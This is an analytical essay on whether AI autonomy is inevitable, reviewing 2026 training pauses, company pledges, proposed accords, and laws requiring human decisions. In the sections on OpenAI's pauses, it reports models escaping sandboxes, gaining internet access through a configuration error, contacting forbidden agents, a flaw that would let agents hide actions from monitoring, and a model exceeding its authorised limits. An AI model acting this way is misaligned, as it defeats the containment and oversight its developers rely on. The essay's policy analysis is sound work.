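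Claims that autonomous AI is inevitable can discourage the people who might change its course. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, David Vivancos calls resistance to AI "an illusion of choice" and warns that those who hesitate will lose the chance to shape how society accepts it. A legislator who believed him would consider how to accept AI rather than whether to. If most of her colleagues did the same, no bill to limit autonomous systems would reach a vote, even one that could have passed.

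A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when the date changed. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Ball evidently hopes his warning will make people angry enough about the silent consensus to prevent what he predicts. People are more likely to act on a forecast of lost control, rather than resign themselves to it, if the forecaster also tells them what they could do.

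## Recent attempts to limit or slow autonomy

In 2026 companies and governments made several attempts to restrain AI, which are the most direct evidence on the premise that nothing will prevent autonomy for long. The companies mostly limited the training of new models and seldom restricted what finished agents may do without approval, so a pause in training is only indirect evidence about autonomy. But it can show whether a company can stop when it sees a reason to, even while competing with others, and any lasting limit on autonomy would depend on that ability.

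### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Since 2023 Anthropic has published the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for itself that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. The policy included a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic removed the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that Anthropic also removed important "tripwires" for self-improving AI. The institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, is campaigning against the company.

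In a prisoner's dilemma between two firms, Anthropic's old promise committed it to keep its safeguards whatever its rival did. The new rule lets it stop only when it would lose little by doing so. If every laboratory adopted this rule, only the leader would pause, and only while it was far ahead. No company would pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

The withdrawal of the pledge is probably the year's best evidence that competition leads companies to abandon restraint, because Anthropic had made the promise publicly and dropped it with competitors in mind. But the change in the rules was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. Nine months later it delayed training its next model, although its policy did not obviously require it to.

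### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI was the first to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer.

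The September pause was shorter but broader. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. It then told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were not supposed to contact. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

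OpenAI, which relies heavily on agents for its research, went without its best agents for those 11 days. It says this put it at a competitive disadvantage but gives no figure. No rival is known to have paused at the same time, and Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's pause ended.

OpenAI says it ended the pause because it had made the repairs, but outsiders can't confirm that this was the reason, rather than Google catching up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards,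 but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. This case is more directly relevant to autonomy than the training pauses are, because OpenAI held back the model for exceeding its authority. The company presumably lost some sales, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about two months. OpenAI classified the newer model as "high" for self-improvement, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

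### Anthropic's decisions in November

According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors in early November that it didn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company, whose shares began trading shortly afterward, was considering a policy update to keep people in control of that work.

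In the statement, Anthropic says what it expects but promises nothing. That expectation, like the company's objection to autonomous weapons, could lapse as the models improve. In the 2 November version of the same filing, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its threshold for progress "dramatically" accelerated by AI, which it defines as roughly double the earlier pace. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026). Between the two versions, METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Reaching the threshold requires Anthropic to consider stronger security and monitoring, but does not require it to stop.

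On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Diario TI reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and that its security teams found and fixed over 18,000 internal problems.

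The second measure limits the use of AI to build AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though the company may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He describes his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

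The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei proposes for the law would total between 360 and 540 days. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models and human researchers could keep working during each wait.

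Another measure of these delays is how much METR's time horizon grows during them. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 9 per cent in 14 days, 30 per cent in six weeks and 77 per cent in 90 days. A 90-day wait across the whole industry would therefore give people noticeably more time to study each generation of models, but a 14-day wait at one company would add very little.

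Investors didn't seem alarmed by the cost. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and the company still had new products to sell. The Bulgarian news site Actualno notes that it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, says that Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

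| Who and when | What the company held back | For how long | Known cost | Whether rivals followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Resources moved to safety | Anthropic also paused some training that summer |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | No figure given | OpenAI was making its own pause |
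| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models | 11 days | A competitive disadvantage, by its own account | No known case |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in about two months | Probably some lost sales | No known case |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None visible in the share price | Not by early December |
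| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Slower research | Not by early December |

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In June, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and suggested a way for laboratories around the world to slow or pause together. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company gave few details beyond citing intermediate-range nuclear missile agreements as a loose model. Anthropic did say that the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

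In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He asked them to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked democratic governments to work with industry to control the pace. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

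OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express. Voicing support required nothing of them, so their later conduct is more informative. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators, but the blogger Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

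Amodei suggests that restraint might spread without a law because companies compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. His account is a useful correction to the idea that competition rewards only speed, but it is the only evidence here for this effect. The effect is also probably strongest for practices that barely slow a company down. A rival might give evaluators access to win over a good engineer, but it seems less likely to give up three months of progress to do so.

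#### The opponents

President Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed with the call. According to Exame, Trump dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence and said his priority was to keep America's lead over China. At a technology fair in Paris in June 2025, Huang had accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that the way to make AI safe is to develop it in the open.

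Huang's company sells the chips that laboratories use to train their models, so it would probably get fewer orders if they slowed down. His argument still has some merit, because outsiders can find flaws that a company has missed or hidden. But it is about who should see the work, and a laboratory could publish everything and still develop models faster than anyone could check them.

Trump's reason is harder to answer, and Amodei partly shares it. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If a pause is infeasible, that supports the claim that autonomy is inevitable, but if it is only undesirable, companies are continuing by choice, and the fact that they haven't stopped is little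 evidence of whether they could. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. His answer would show which objection he relies on.

#### Agreements and the problem of checking them

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Amodei welcomed both steps. Neither limits what anyone may build or how much an agent may do without approval. They could still make limits easier to agree on later, because each government would know more about what the other was doing.

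OpenAI's proposal of 30 November goes further on paper. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman want shared standards that cap how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand what it did. Before passing each set level of capability, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first level, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

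OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The plan also leaves open who would enforce the limits. It therefore does not yet offer the credible proof of slowing down that Anthropic asked for in June.

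Amodei wants the law to enforce standards, as it does for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger everyone. Under his plan, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use, but he gives no values for the levels of capability that would trigger a block. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, thinks Anthropic's lobbying is aimed at minimal oversight, regardless of what the company writes in its essays. A draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws, but Amodei now wants states to be free to set stricter rules.

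Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If Congress passed it, the ban would be a much harder test of the inevitability claim than any pause has been.

### Laws that require a person to decide

Other laws restrict autonomy directly by requiring human judgement in particular decisions, and they have lasted much longer than any company's pause. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has given people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by machines when the effects are legal or similarly serious, with some exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a lender can't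 always avoid the rule by having an employee give final approval.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing AI in "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and border control, be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026 for most such uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

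The main delay is 16 months. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 22-fold in that time, so the duties may first apply to systems very different from those lawmakers had in mind. The postponement shows that industry pressure and practical difficulties can weaken a law before it takes effect. But the EU didn't repeal the duties, and a company that plans to sell hiring software there in 2028 still has to design it so that a person can overrule it.

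California has banned firing decisions made by AI alone, which limits authority autonomy. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated management in 2025. How much the new rule protects workers depends on what counts as a human decision. If software recommends 200 dismissals and a manager has two hours to review them, she can spend an average of 36 seconds on each. She could comply on paper while deciding almost nothing, unless the law also requires that she have the time, the information and the power to refuse.

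These laws don't slow the technology, and their supporters don't have to prove that the laws could. Employers in other places may follow different rules, but moving a warehouse out of California is much harder than moving a computer program.

### Proposals to forbid full autonomy

Mitchell et al. and Adewumi et al. would draw the line earlier, at development. Mitchell et al. examined how different levels of autonomy affect values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Some of these risks reinforce one another. For example, an agent that can read a user's messages threatens the user's privacy, and if it can also send messages without asking, one mistake can leak private information. Adewumi et al. offer twelve arguments against full autonomy and answer six objections. They mainly argue that responsible human oversight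 is needed to limit the harm from systems whose values may differ from people's.

The obvious objection is that nobody could enforce such a ban. A developer can remove an approval step on a private computer by changing a few lines of code. It would also be hard to define what to ban. Coding agents already write and run programs, so a ban on everything in the last row of Mitchell and colleagues' table would outlaw products that millions of people use. A ban on machines that set their own goals, which Adewumi and colleagues want, would cover far fewer products, but inspectors would have no agreed test for whether a machine does this.

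This objection succeeds against a ban that has to prevent every case, but is much weaker against one that only has to prevent most. The police don't catch every unlicensed driver, yet most drivers have licences. A government could hold companies liable for whatever their unsupervised agents do, refuse to enforce contracts those agents sign, or make a licence depend on keeping a person in charge. Institutions such as banks couldn't ignore these rules, even if hobbyists could.

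The largest systems also depend on equipment that is hard to hide. Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia. The rules had a different purpose, but they show that a government can still change where the world's most valuable AI hardware goes. That kind of control would help enforce a limit on training, though it would do less to stop people from giving too much authority to existing models.

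### What would show whether competition prevails

The year's events can be read in two opposite ways. Companies stopped even though they expected to lose ground, which suggests that they have a choice. But they resumed after days or weeks, which suggests that competition decides in the end. Both readings predict short pauses, so the pauses can't show which is right. Barnett and colleagues never denied that people could cause delays.

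A longer pause would be more informative, and how long it needs to be depends on the company's lead. According to Diario TI, Amodei thinks American laboratories are usually a few months apart and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead loses about an eighth of it by stopping for 11 days and nearly half by stopping for six weeks, so it is still ahead when it resumes. Restraint by one company would be a real test only if it continued after a rival had overtaken it, which would require a pause of at least several months. A pause by the United States as a whole would probably have to last more than a year.

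If one company gives up a long pause because its rivals kept going, that doesn't show whether all of them could pause together. The fairest test of joint restraint would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese laboratories, and would let inspectors check what each was doing. If such an agreement held for several years even though members could have gained by breaking it, that would be strong evidence against the strict claim that AI will inevitably become autonomous. The argument that competition prevents restraint would be much stronger than it is now if the agreement collapsed as soon as one member saw an advantage in leaving.

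A company's reason for holding back a model also matters. A company that withholds an unreliable model may only be protecting its reputation, as a carmaker does when it recalls a car with bad brakes. None of the cases in 2026 shows a company refusing to let a reliable and profitable agent act alone. To find out whether people can limit autonomy that works, researchers would have to follow such agents after they became reliable and record how many employers still required human approval, and whether the people approving the work actually checked it.

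So far, the first reading better explains why the pauses happened, and the second better explains their length. Companies voluntarily gave up a little progress, then asked governments to make their rivals do the same. Firms would do this if they could not slow down for long unless their rivals did too, but also if they wanted credit for caution while giving up little. These two motives should be easier to tell apart once restraint requires larger sacrifices.

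Anthropic may provide an early case. Amodei says he will extend the delay to its next model if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If it extends the delay while Google or OpenAI releases something better, it will be giving up its competitive position, which none of the pauses in 2026 clearly required. If it starts on time, outsiders will need to know whether it met its safety targets, which at present Anthropic itself decides.
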